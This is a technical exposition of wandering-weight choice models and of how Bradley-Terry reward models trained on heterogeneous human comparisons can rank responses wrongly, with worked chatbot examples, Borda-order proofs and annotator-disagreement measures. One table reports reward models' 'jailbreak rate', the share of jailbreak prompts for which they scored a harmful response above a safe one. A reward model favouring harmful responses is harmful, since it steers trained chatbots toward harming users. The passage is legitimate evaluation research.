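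Different positions and centroids can give the same choice probabilities for the three chatbot answers. For example, C can stay at (0, 0) while A moves from (1, 3) to (1, 6.245), B moves from (0.8, 0) to (0.8406, 1.456), and the centroid lengthens from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The three probabilities are still 0.527, 0.624 and 0.841, so no number of repetitions of these comparisons could distinguish the new values from the old ones. But B is now warmer than C, and the certainty ceiling has risen from 0.841 to 0.977.

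Option errors add one parameter, the size of the errors relative to the coordinates. The wandering ideal point model also has one more parameter than the pure vector model, because rescaling its distances changes the probabilities unless the spread of the ideal points changes too. With two dimensions, the ideal point model has 17 parameters for the 36 celebrity pairs.

Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025) point out in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions*, for a wider class of models, that having fewer parameters than observations does not guarantee that the data determine the parameters. The pure vector model with one attribute is a simple example. With nine options, it has eight parameters and 36 probabilities. Yet every probability equals either Φ(μ) or Φ(−μ), so choices can reveal the order of the options but not the spacing between them. If different parameter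 values imply the same probabilities, no estimator can reliably approach the true values, however large the sample.

### Inferred and measured attributes

If a researcher has measured the options' attributes, or takes them from the internal features of a neural network, the coordinates are known. DeSarbo and colleagues call this an external analysis, whereas an internal analysis infers the coordinates from choices. In the pure model, only μ and Σ then need to be estimated, with R + R(R+1)/2 − 1 free parameters. For two attributes, that is four parameters, regardless of the number of options.

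Measured attributes also let the model predict choices between options that nobody has compared. In an internal analysis, a new option's coordinates are unknown until people compare it with others. The axes also have no names, so someone has to interpret them, as with the celebrity map.

The measured options must differ in varied ways. If the ratio of the difference in accuracy to the difference in warmth is the same for every pair of answers, all the differences lie along one line. We can then estimate only one probability from the data, which is not enough to determine four parameters.

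A neural network may supply a thousand features, in which case Σ alone has 500,500 distinct entries. DeSarbo and colleagues' program includes an intermediate option, which makes the coordinates on a few dimensions weighted sums of measured features. Applied to the vector model, this gives an option with features h the coordinates x = Γ'h, where Γ is a matrix of weights to estimate. Then

y·x = y·(Γ'h) = (Γy)·h,

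so the person applies wandering weights Γy to the features themselves. Those weights have mean Γμ and covariance matrix ΓΓ'. With a thousand features and two dimensions, the number of free parameters falls to 2,000. The price is an assumption that all the weights shift together in just two ways.

An internal analysis of one person's preferences needs many repetitions, which DeSarbo and colleagues say are difficult to collect. Without them, the wandering vector and wandering ideal point models can estimate only one centroid for the whole sample, and that estimate may be imprecise if people differ a lot. DeSarbo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each consumer a fixed ideal point, but the resulting model again implies strong transitivity. When the options' attributes are measured, there is less need to repeat the same question, because comparisons of different pairs all help estimate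 the same μ and Σ.

### What choices leave undetermined

Pairwise comparisons can't determine the absolute size of utility, because multiplying all of a person's weights by ten changes none of their choices. They therefore can't show whether one person cares ten times as much about accuracy as another. Choices reveal the direction of the centroid and its length relative to the spread of the weights around it. Setting Σ to the identity for everyone gives all people the same spread by convention, so a longer centroid means more consistent tastes, not necessarily stronger ones.

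Comparisons do not determine a zero point for utility either. Cattelan notes that a researcher can therefore put the options from two studies on a common scale only if at least one option appears in both. Finding a zero point requires further assumptions or another experiment, such as one in which people can choose to receive nothing.

The variances and covariances of the options' momentary values are also partly a matter of convention. If a person's good mood adds the same random amount to the value of every option, that changes the variances and covariances without changing any choice. In Cattelan's example with three options, independent values that all have variance 1, as in Case V, lead to the same choice probabilities as values with variances 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and covariances 0.125, 0 and 0.375. Tsai, in *Remarks on the identifiability of thurstonian ranking models*, groups such covariance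 matrices into classes whose members no choice data can tell apart.

Moving the origin has this effect in the wandering vector model. With answer C at the origin, the utilities of A, B and C have variances of 10, 0.64 and 0. If we shift all three answers so that A is at the origin, the variances become 0, 9.04 and 10. Comparisons therefore give information only about how the difference between the utilities of A and C fluctuates, not about which of the two fluctuates more.

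When everyone judges all the pairs, their combined answers provide more information about the covariances than the separate choice probabilities do, but still don't fully determine them. *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* (Tsai, 2003) examines which covariance structures are equivalent in this setting. *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) uses Tsai's results for a model with unrestricted covariances and an extra error for each pair. With n options, where n is at least three, a researcher must impose n + 2 constraints: one on the means, n on the covariances and one on the scale.

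Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández suggest setting every variance to 1, so that the covariances become correlations, and fixing the sum of one option's correlations with the others. Many other solutions fit equally well. From a solution with means m, correlation matrix P and pair-error variances Ω, anyone can produce another by choosing a positive number c and computing

√c·m,  cP + (1 − c)J,  cΩ,

where J is a matrix of ones and c must leave a valid correlation matrix. Cattelan's analysis of the Vienna students' choices between universities shows what is at stake. In one solution, the correlation between the values of London and Barcelona is 0.058. Choosing c = 1.13 turns it into −0.064. The fit is exactly the same, so the students' choices cannot settle even the sign.

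### Several comparisons under one draw

The binomial likelihood assumes that each comparison has its own draw of weights. But several answers depend on the same draw if a person's weights stay the same for a whole session, or in the group version of the model, where each person keeps the same weights throughout.

In the chatbot example, A would beat both B and C with probability 0.329 if each comparison had its own draw. With a single draw for both, the probability is 0.518, because A's warmth usually decides both choices. A person who has chosen A over B will choose A over C on that same draw about 98% of the time, so the second answer adds little information.

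Treating such answers as independent can make an estimate look far too precise. Suppose a person compares A and C ten times in each of 20 sessions, with one set of weights per session. In the pure model, all ten answers in a session are the same. The standard error of the observed share is about 10.8 percentage points, but treating the answers as 200 independent choices gives 3.4.

Assuming that choices are independent can also overstate the uncertainty. Suppose a person compares A with B and A with C once each in 100 sessions, and a researcher estimates the difference between the probabilities of choosing A in the two comparisons. The two answers usually agree, so much of the chance variation cancels. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 percentage points, whereas the formula for independent choices gives 7.0. Tsai and Böckenholt (2001), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor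 and ideal point models*, call ignoring this dependence "a serious model misspecification".

A correct likelihood has to consider all the answers from one draw together. With option errors that are fresh for each comparison, the likelihood of a session is

L = ∫ Π Φ( y·(a − b) / (√2·τ) ) f(y) dy,

where the product runs over the session's comparisons, a is the option that the person chose in each, and f is the density of N(μ, Σ). For any particular weights y, the answers are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The integral then averages over the weights that the person might have had.

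Without any such error, a single inconsistent answer would contradict the model. Four options form six pairs, so there are 64 possible patterns of answers, of which only 24 correspond to a ranking. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández note that Thurstone's model gives the other 40 a probability of zero if a single draw determines all of a person's answers. The pure wandering vector model with two attributes allows even fewer patterns, because turning the arrow through a full circle produces at most 12 different rankings. Yoshio Takane therefore proposed in 1987 adding an error for each pair to the model.

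With two or three attributes, a computer can evaluate the session integral numerically. Thurstonian models with unrestricted covariances are much harder to fit. For the 303 Vienna students and their six universities, the full likelihood involves 303 integrals, each with 5 or 15 dimensions depending on how the researcher sets up the problem.

Monte Carlo EM, which Tsai and Böckenholt adapted, avoids these integrals through simulation. In the simplest case of the wandering vector model, with known attributes and no option errors, a program would start with a guess for μ and Σ, simulate many sets of weights for each session, and keep those that agree with the recorded choices. If a person chose B over C and C over A, for instance, the weight on accuracy must be positive and the weight on warmth clearly negative. The program would then take the mean and covariance matrix of the retained weights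 as its new μ and Σ, and repeat until the estimates settle. Tsai and Böckenholt report that their version converges quickly even with sparse data.

Cattelan instead favours pairwise likelihood, which takes a person's answers two at a time. Each Vienna student's 15 answers form 105 pairs of answers, and computing the probability of each pair requires only a two-dimensional normal distribution. Because each answer appears in many pairs, the ordinary standard errors would be wrong. Cattelan corrects them with the matrix H⁻¹JH⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the pairwise log-likelihood curves at its peak, and J (here not a matrix of ones) measures how much its slope varies between people. Ordinary likelihood ratio tests also need correcting.

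Cattelan tested the method on simulated choices by 100 people among four options. For the harder of two models, full maximum likelihood performed best, but its search sometimes stopped at a point that was not a maximum. The average pairwise estimate was off by at most 16.1%, compared with 44.1% for an established shortcut that first estimates the correlations between answers and then fits the model to them. The 95% confidence intervals from pairwise likelihood contained the true variances and covariances in 91% to 94% of simulated datasets. These results depend on having many people who answer independently. If a single person's weights drift slowly, a long record of that person's choices does not provide independent samples for estimating J.

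### What the normal distribution contributes

If people compare each pair of options only once, assuming strong transitivity allows nearly the same accuracy as assuming a model such as Bradley-Terry. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* proves that under moderate transitivity alone, even the best method's worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumptions.

Repeating every comparison many times would still work, because each pair's probability could then be estimated directly. But 100 options form 4,950 pairs, and reducing every standard error to 2.5 percentage points or less could take 400 choices per pair, or almost two million in total. A wandering vector model with two attributes describes the same 4,950 probabilities with 198 parameters. Its predictions about pairs that nobody has compared come from its additional assumptions, chiefly that there are few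 attributes and that the weights are normally distributed.

When assumptions like these are wrong, adding more options does not necessarily reduce the error. The same paper gives the example of a person who always picks the car with much better fuel economy but otherwise decides by comfort. The person chooses car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. These choices can satisfy strong transitivity, but no model based on score differences fits them. The first two probabilities require u(1) − u(2) to exceed u(3) − u(4), so u(1) − u(3) must exceed u(2) − u(4), but the last two require the opposite. In simulations with a similar structure, the error of a fitted Thurstone model stayed above a constant as the number of options grew, while a method without fixed scores kept improving.

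Some departures from normality matter less than others. Cheng and colleagues study elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed t distribution. If the weights follow a non-normal member of this family, the choice probability still depends on the difference in mean utility divided by a distance, and only the function Φ changes.

Other departures can leave the choice probabilities unchanged. When the weights are drawn anew for each comparison, a choice probability shows only how often they fall on one side of a line through the origin. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy, and wants more of it on half of the trials and less on the other half. Another cares only about warmth, and varies in the same way. If two answers differ in both accuracy and warmth, each annotator chooses either answer half the time. Choice probabilities likewise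 cannot distinguish between distributions that are symmetric about the origin, or between mixtures that differ only in such a symmetric part. A researcher who assumes a normal distribution with a nonzero centroid obtains a unique μ and Σ up to scale, but even a perfect fit to the choice probabilities cannot confirm that the weights are normal.

Several comparisons under one draw can reveal the difference. If each annotator compares C with an accurate, warm answer at (1, 1) and with an accurate, cold answer at (1, −1) before their weights change, the first annotator will prefer either both answers to C or neither, while the second will prefer exactly one.

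## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn when preferences wander?

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't reproduce the choices in the chatbot example, where the person picks B over C more reliably than A over C. Training still produces the scores whose choice probabilities come closest to the person's, but those scores can rank two answers in the wrong order.

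### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what "closest" means. Suppose people choose the first option of a pair with probability p, and the model predicts q. Over many comparisons of that pair, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest when q = p. Its excess over that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

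KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The lowest possible expected loss doesn't depend on the reward model's scores, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's. It minimises the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the true probabilities exactly, training recovers them for every pair in the data, given enough comparisons and a flexible enough network. Otherwise, it projects the true probabilities onto the Bradley-Terry family, which means it finds the member with the smallest weighted average divergence.

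Pukdee and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons. They altered the choice probabilities from a Bradley-Terry model so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the nearest Bradley-Terry model the same. After 131,072 comparisons, networks trained on either version came close to the same scores, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original choices and 0.07 for the altered ones. But their predicted choice probabilities were much less accurate for the altered choices, off by 6.6 percentage points on average compared with 2.8 for the original ones.

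In the chatbot example, if every pair is equally common and C's score is set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.89 for A and 1.13 for B.

| Pair | Person's choice probability | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.527 | 0.441 |
| A and C | 0.624 | 0.710 |
| B and C | 0.841 | 0.756 |

The reward model ranks B above A, although A has the higher mean utility and wins their direct comparison. The model's scores give an average divergence of 0.0178. Any scores that rank A equal to or above B fit worse, with an average divergence of at least 0.0210.

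A linear reward model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of accuracy and warmth, gives the same three scores with weights of 1.41 on accuracy and −0.17 on warmth. It penalises warmth, although the person is neutral about it on average. A cold answer at (1, −3) would score 1.93, well above A, even though the two have the same mean utility. A chatbot trained to maximise this reward would become colder. The error comes from the choice of answers, since the only warm one loses some of its comparisons because of its warmth. If the dataset also contained the cold answer, with all pairs equally common, the effects of warmth and coldness would cancel and the fitted weight on warmth would be zero.

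### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

At the best fit, no small change to any score reduces the loss. For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted choice probability minus the true one. If all pairs are equally common, adding these slopes over the comparisons that involve option a gives

Σ [ logistic(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a,c) ] = 0,

where r is the fitted score and the sum runs over every other option c. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each option, even if it gets every single pair wrong. A's two choice probabilities add up to 1.151, as do the two fitted ones. B's add up to 1.315 and C's to 0.535.

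The model predicts that the higher-scoring of two options will win more than half of their direct comparisons and do better than the other against every third option. The higher-scoring option therefore has more predicted wins in total, and so more actual wins. This means that the fitted model ranks options by their Borda scores, where an option's Borda score is its average probability of being chosen over the alternatives. The Borda scores here are 0.575 for A, 0.657 for B and 0.267 for C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for reward models that can give every option any score, building on earlier work on ranking from comparisons.

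The Borda score favours options that beat weak opponents reliably. B does this, while A's warmth makes both of its comparisons uncertain.

In voting, the Borda rule can reject an option that a majority prefers to every other. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red above green and green above blue, and three rank blue above red and red above green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, but red beats green by five to none. Red therefore has seven votes in total, blue six and green two, so a reward model would favour red. The rule also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to four and blue would come first.

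A Condorcet winner is an option that wins every majority comparison. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that maximising a fitted reward finds this option if people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, but may miss it otherwise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that reward models can contradict majorities even when people compare all pairs equally often.

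*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, that reward learning does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But with only one label per pair, the recorded majority is that label. The same evaluator might choose differently on another trial, and most other people might disagree.

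### How the dataset decides the ranking

The ranking of A and B depends on how often the dataset pairs them. Suppose that A and B appear together w times as often as each of the other two pairs. To find where the order flips, give A and B the same score s. The slopes for A and B are then zero if

w[½ − p(A,B)] + logistic(s) − p(A,C) = 0,

w[½ − p(B,A)] + logistic(s) − p(B,C) = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and using p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B), gives

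w = [p(B,C) − p(A,C)] / [2p(A,B) − 1] = 0.217 / 0.053 ≈ 4.1.

| Frequency of A-B pairs relative to each other pair | Share of all comparisons | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 4.1 | 67% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 83% | 1.04 | 0.98 |

The person's preferences are the same in every row. These are the scores that training reaches with unlimited comparisons, so more data won't change them.

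Developers rarely set these frequencies by hand. They usually sample responses from a language model, so a pair is common if both of its responses are common. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learned order then follows a weighted Borda score, in which each competing response counts in proportion to how often the language model produces it. If A and B are equally common in the chatbot example, A ranks above B only if C makes up less than about 11% of the responses. The same annotator's choices would therefore put B above A if the language model often writes inaccurate answers, and A above B if it seldom does.

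The threshold can be even lower. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the first two.

Weighting a pair more heavily in the loss has the same effect as collecting it more often, so developers can also change the ranking after they have collected the data.

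### Contested attributes shrink score differences

Mixed logit combines wandering weights with Gumbel errors. The probability of choosing a over b is the average of logistic(β·d) over the weights β, where d = a − b. If β has the distribution N(μ, Σ), this average can be approximated well.

The derivation uses the close match between the logistic function and a rescaled normal distribution function: logistic(x) ≈ Φ(kx), with k² = π/8. (Here π is the number 3.14, not a strength.) The utility difference β·d is normal with mean μ·d and variance d'Σd. Averaging Φ(kX) over a normal variable X with mean m and variance s² gives exactly Φ(km / √(1 + k²s²)). Converting back to the logistic function, we get

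p(a,b) ≈ logistic( μ·d / √(1 + π·d'Σd/8) ).

The person's choices look like those of someone with fixed utilities whose difference has been divided by the square root. For the three answers, with μ = (1, 0) and Σ = I, the results are:

| Pair | Difference in mean utility | Divisor | Apparent difference | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 2.13 | 0.09 | 0.523 |
| A and C | 1 | 2.22 | 0.45 | 0.611 |
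| B and C | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.671 |

The approximation is accurate here, since the exact probability for B and C is 0.669. The divisor is large for any pair that differs a lot in a contested attribute, meaning one whose weight varies widely from trial to trial. The division shrinks A's advantage over C by more than half, but B's by only about a tenth.

Each pair has its own divisor, so the apparent differences aren't additive. The difference between A and C should be the sum of the other two, 0.81, but it is only 0.45. The Bradley-Terry fit is a compromise between these differences, in which pairs that are compared more often count more.

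When the weights vary only a little, the expansion that Shirali and colleagues use leads to the same conclusion. They take the logistic function at the average difference and add half its curvature there times the variance of the difference. The curvature is negative for positive differences, so variation pulls the choice probability down towards one half.

### Hidden context

Wandering weights are one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's mood or identity, or the instructions they received.

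Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned reward ranks options by mean utility if hidden context adds an independent error with the same distribution to every option, as in Case V. The wandering vector model meets neither condition. With C at the origin, A's momentary utility varies much more than B's, and the two are correlated because the same weights apply to both.

They also proved that the learned order can be wrong even when the majority favours the option with the higher mean utility in every pair. This happens in the chatbot example, where the majority choices rank the answers A, B, C, which is also the order of their mean utilities.

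Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, describes a simple example with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. Every option's mean utility is therefore its number, so option 1 is best on average. But option 1 has a Borda score of only 0.55, the same as option 0.45, while options just below 0.8 score almost 0.9. A neural network trained on these comparisons gave its highest scores to options just below 0.8, as the theory predicts.

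Siththaranjan and colleagues use percentiles to explain how mean utility differs from the Borda score. Mean utility averages an option's utility across contexts, whereas the Borda score averages its rank among the alternatives. If a few people value an option enormously, they raise its Borda score no more than if they had only slightly preferred it to everything else. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US pay for college. Most of the students have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the reward model gives the information a lower score, even though it helps the students who need it far more than it inconveniences the rest. The researchers acknowledge that giving extreme preferences their full weight can also be dangerous.

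They then looked for hidden context in a real dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them doesn't receive the criterion as an input. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

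| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. Other ways of averaging the two objectives could also have given a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%, so the result is evidence that hidden context matters in practice, but it doesn't specifically support the Borda rule.

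### Summaries and electric cars

When groups of people disagree, the Borda order can favour an option that nobody likes much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths. Each group's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
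| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Two groups choose medium over short with probability 0.73, and the third does so with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.503. The same holds for medium against long. In each comparison, the remaining group's strong preference against medium has little effect on the average because a choice probability can't fall below zero. The fitted model scores medium summaries only about 0.013 higher, but a system that always gives the highest-scoring response would always write a medium one. A single person whose preferences matched each group's a third of the time would produce the same data.

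Shirali and colleagues also looked for this effect in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for every answer from how often the group gave it. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each answer served as an alternative changed the Borda winner.

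Such changes were possible for 306 of the 1,519 questions they analysed, and affected the top answer for 136. In most cases, though, the Borda order agreed with the order of average rewards, perhaps because the groups often answered alike. The evidence is also indirect, because respondents picked one answer from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the researchers had to calculate the comparisons from a model. Saying how likely you are to buy an electric car is also rather different from judging which of two responses is better.

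### Why average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because populations with opposite average preferences can produce the same choices.

For example, suppose 55% of choices favour response a over response b. Everyone might choose a with probability 0.55, which under Bradley-Terry means a reward difference of 0.20 in favour of a. Or 60% of people might choose a with probability 0.9 and the other 40% with probability 0.025. The two groups' reward differences are then 2.20 and −3.66, so the average across everyone is −0.15, in favour of b. If nobody records who made each choice, the two datasets look the same.

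Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of how rewards determine choice probabilities. One of their proofs starts with a population whose average rewards rank the responses in some order. They multiply everyone's rewards by a large number γ, then add enough indifferent people that the original group makes up only 1/γ of the population. The average rewards are unchanged, but as γ grows, nearly all the comparisons come from indifferent people, who choose at random. An algorithm that needs only a fixed number of comparisons would have to find the right ranking from almost entirely random choices. Since a population with the opposite ranking can be diluted in the same way, no such algorithm can be right about both.

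In the wandering vector model, by contrast, choices do reveal the order of mean utilities, because the model assumes that the weights are normally distributed. Under that assumption, the option with the higher mean utility wins more than half the time. This rules out the second population in the example above, where a large group with a moderate preference outvotes a smaller group with a strong one. It also rules out a population in which almost everyone is indifferent and a few people have enormous rewards.

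But the information about mean utilities then comes from the assumption rather than the data. If the true distribution is skewed, the model can rank the means in the wrong order with high confidence.

The assumption also doesn't guarantee that a manageable number of comparisons will be enough. In the chatbot example, it takes about 960 comparisons of A and B for the majority to favour A with 95% probability. If the weight on warmth had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, it would take about 96,000, even though the mean utilities would be the same. The coin-toss proof therefore still applies to normal weights unless their spread is also limited.

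### When the right order is enough

The main defence of Bradley-Terry reward models is that they only need to put responses in the right order, even if they predict choice probabilities incorrectly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this is enough because developers use a reward model to find good responses, and any increasing function of the true reward is highest for the same response. They call correct ordering "order consistency", and prove that a reward model which agrees closely enough with annotators' choices will usually also agree with the true order.

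Their proof assumes that the probability of an annotator choosing the better response depends only on the difference in utility and increases with it. Wandering weights violate this assumption, so B can beat C more reliably than A beats C.

The guarantee also requires the reward model to match more than 85% of annotators' choices, which may be impossible. If the InstructGPT annotators judged independently, their rate of agreement implies that even a model that always predicted the majority choice would match at most about 84% of individual choices.

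Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry, an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether a response will win without using its opponent as input. If all pairs are equally common, a response's probability of winning is its Borda score, so the classifier would still rank B above A.

The defence does hold if choices are strongly transitive and either the pairs are equally common or the responses are sampled independently. Under strong transitivity, an option that wins a direct comparison also does at least as well as its rival against every third option, so its Borda score can't be lower. Wandering preferences are strongly transitive when all the options are about equally far apart, or when they hardly differ in contested attributes. If every answer in the example were equally warm, the reward model would rank the answers correctly by accuracy.

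Developers can also build datasets that a Bradley-Terry model is certain to fit. Pukdee and colleagues proved that it fits whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are generated independently, for example by a strong language model and a weak one. The responses are not independent if someone creates the preferred one by editing the rejected one. With a strong and a weak model, a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce it. These scores reflect the difference between the two models, which may not match what people prefer.

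A reward model can predict choices well even when it ranks the options in the wrong order. In the chatbot example, the model picks the wrong favourite only for A and B, where the person is almost undecided. Its predictions match 64.6% of the person's choices, compared with 66.4% for the best possible predictions. Similarly, when Shirali and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated comparisons by three groups who wanted long, short and medium-length text, the model's order agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases. A developer who checks only a reward model's accuracy could therefore easily miss a reversal at the top of the ranking.

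Reversals can be more serious when there are more options. If all pairs are equally common and moderate transitivity holds, then with three options, A can rank below an option B that it beats only if A wins less than two-thirds of their direct comparisons. With n options, the limit is (n − 1)/n, so with ten, A could beat B almost 90% of the time and still rank below it.

The right order is enough when developers use a reward model to pick the best of several responses. When they train a language model on the reward, the size of the reward differences also matters, because they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e^(difference in reward/β). If β = 1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the ratio by 2.7 in favor of the better response. If variation in a contested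 attribute has shrunk the difference to 0.45, the factor is only 1.6.

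## Is the variation error, shifting weights or disagreement between people?

A reward model tends to give two responses nearly equal scores when annotators split evenly between them, whatever the reason for the split. Such a split could have at least five causes, which differ in what would happen if the same annotator compared the two responses again.

| Source of the split | What happens | If the same annotator answers again |
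|---|---|---|
| Slips | The annotator misreads a response or presses the wrong button | Usually gives the intended answer |
| Hard comparisons | The annotator has a stable preference but struggles to tell which response satisfies it | May change |
| Shifting weights | The annotator cares about different attributes at different times | May change, along with answers to similar questions |
| Disagreement | Annotators have different but stable preferences | Repeats the answer |
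| Forced choice | The annotator has no preference and picks one anyway | May change |

Slips alone rarely explain an even split, because they would have to be far more common than Christiano and colleagues assumed. Some people may also randomise on purpose, which would explain why most of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants changed their answers even when the same question was repeated several times in a row.

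The source of the variation matters for judging how much is at stake in a choice. Si gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in cost, doctors and covered services. People may choose inconsistently between two such plans because they are hard to compare, even though one is much better for them. An analyst who treats the inconsistency as a sign that the plans are about equally good will greatly underestimate the harm of choosing the wrong one.

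### Shifting weights or hard comparisons?

Pairwise choices can't distinguish shifting weights from hard comparisons if the weights are drawn afresh on each trial. To see why, write the momentary utility difference between options a and b, with d = a − b, as

y·d = μ·d + (y − μ)·d.

The term μ·d is the difference in mean utility, which is the same on every trial. The term (y − μ)·d is normal with mean 0 and variance d'Σd. In the wandering vector model, this second term represents a change in what the person wants.

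Now suppose the person's weights are always μ, but they misjudge the difference between the options by an error e(a,b). If this error is normal with mean 0 and variance d'Σd, it tends to be larger for options that are further apart. The person chooses a whenever μ·d + e(a,b) is positive, which has the same probability as in the wandering vector model. If the errors are independent across trials, every possible sequence of choices has the same probability under both accounts, so more data would not distinguish them, even if the researcher knew who made each choice.

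In the chatbot example, the person chooses C over A on 37.6% of trials. If the weights wander, the person wants C whenever they choose it, so they lose nothing. If they misjudge a fixed difference, each choice of C over A is a mistake that loses one unit of utility, for an average loss of 0.376 units per trial. Choosing C over B loses only 0.8 units and happens on 15.9% of trials, so the average loss is 0.127 units, about a third of the loss for A and C.

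If each person answers only once, stable disagreement is a third possibility, which the researcher can rule out by asking the same people again.

### What repeated answers reveal

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which kinds of data can separate which sources of variation. It considers one question at a time. An answer scores +1 if the annotator prefers the first response, −1 if they prefer the second and 0 if they have no preference. Each annotator has an average score, t, over the many times they might answer the question. Someone who would choose the first response 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time has t = 0.8.

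Three quantities describe the annotators as a group:

- The lean, m, is the mean of t across annotators.
- Persistent disagreement, V, is the variance of t across annotators.
- The undecided share, α, is the average probability that an annotator has no preference.

When annotators have to choose, Saravanan and colleagues assume that the undecided ones toss a fair coin. The probability of choosing the first response is then (1 + m)/2, so anonymous choices reveal m and nothing else. A 50-50 split always means that m is zero, but it can come from three very different worlds:

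| World | Lean | Persistent disagreement | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference on each trial, which favours either response half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the annotators always prefer the first response and half always prefer the second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference and everyone guesses | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mixtures of these are possible too. For a given lean m, the undecided share α can take any value up to 1 − |m|, and persistent disagreement V any value up to 1 − α − m². Suppose 70% of choices favour the first response, so that m = 0.4. The undecided share could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. At 0.6, 40% of annotators would firmly prefer the first response and the rest would choose at random. If nobody is undecided, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

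Repeated answers from the same annotator reveal V. The proof multiplies two forced answers, each scored +1 or −1. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is

(1 − average product)/2.

Two answers from different annotators are independent and each has mean m, so their average product is m². For two answers from one annotator, Saravanan and colleagues assume that the answers are independent given that annotator's t. The average product for that annotator is then t². Across all annotators it is m² + V, because the mean of a squared variable is its squared mean plus its variance. This gives

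disagreement between annotators = (1 − m²)/2,

disagreement within an annotator = (1 − m² − V)/2.

The difference between the two rates is V/2, half of the persistent disagreement.

Suppose half of the annotators choose the first response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Their average answers are 0.8 and −0.8, so m = 0 and V = 0.64. Two different annotators disagree half the time. A single annotator asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The difference is 32 percentage points, which is half of 0.64. If every annotator instead chose each response half the time, both rates would be 50% and V would be zero.

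Small amounts of persistent disagreement are hard to detect. When the split is close to even, about 400 annotators would have to answer the same question twice for a V of 0.1 to be two standard errors above zero. The obvious estimate of V, the average product minus the square of the average answer, is also slightly too low, because chance variation inflates the square. If the split is even and the average answer comes from only ten people answering once each, the estimate is too low by 0.1 on average.

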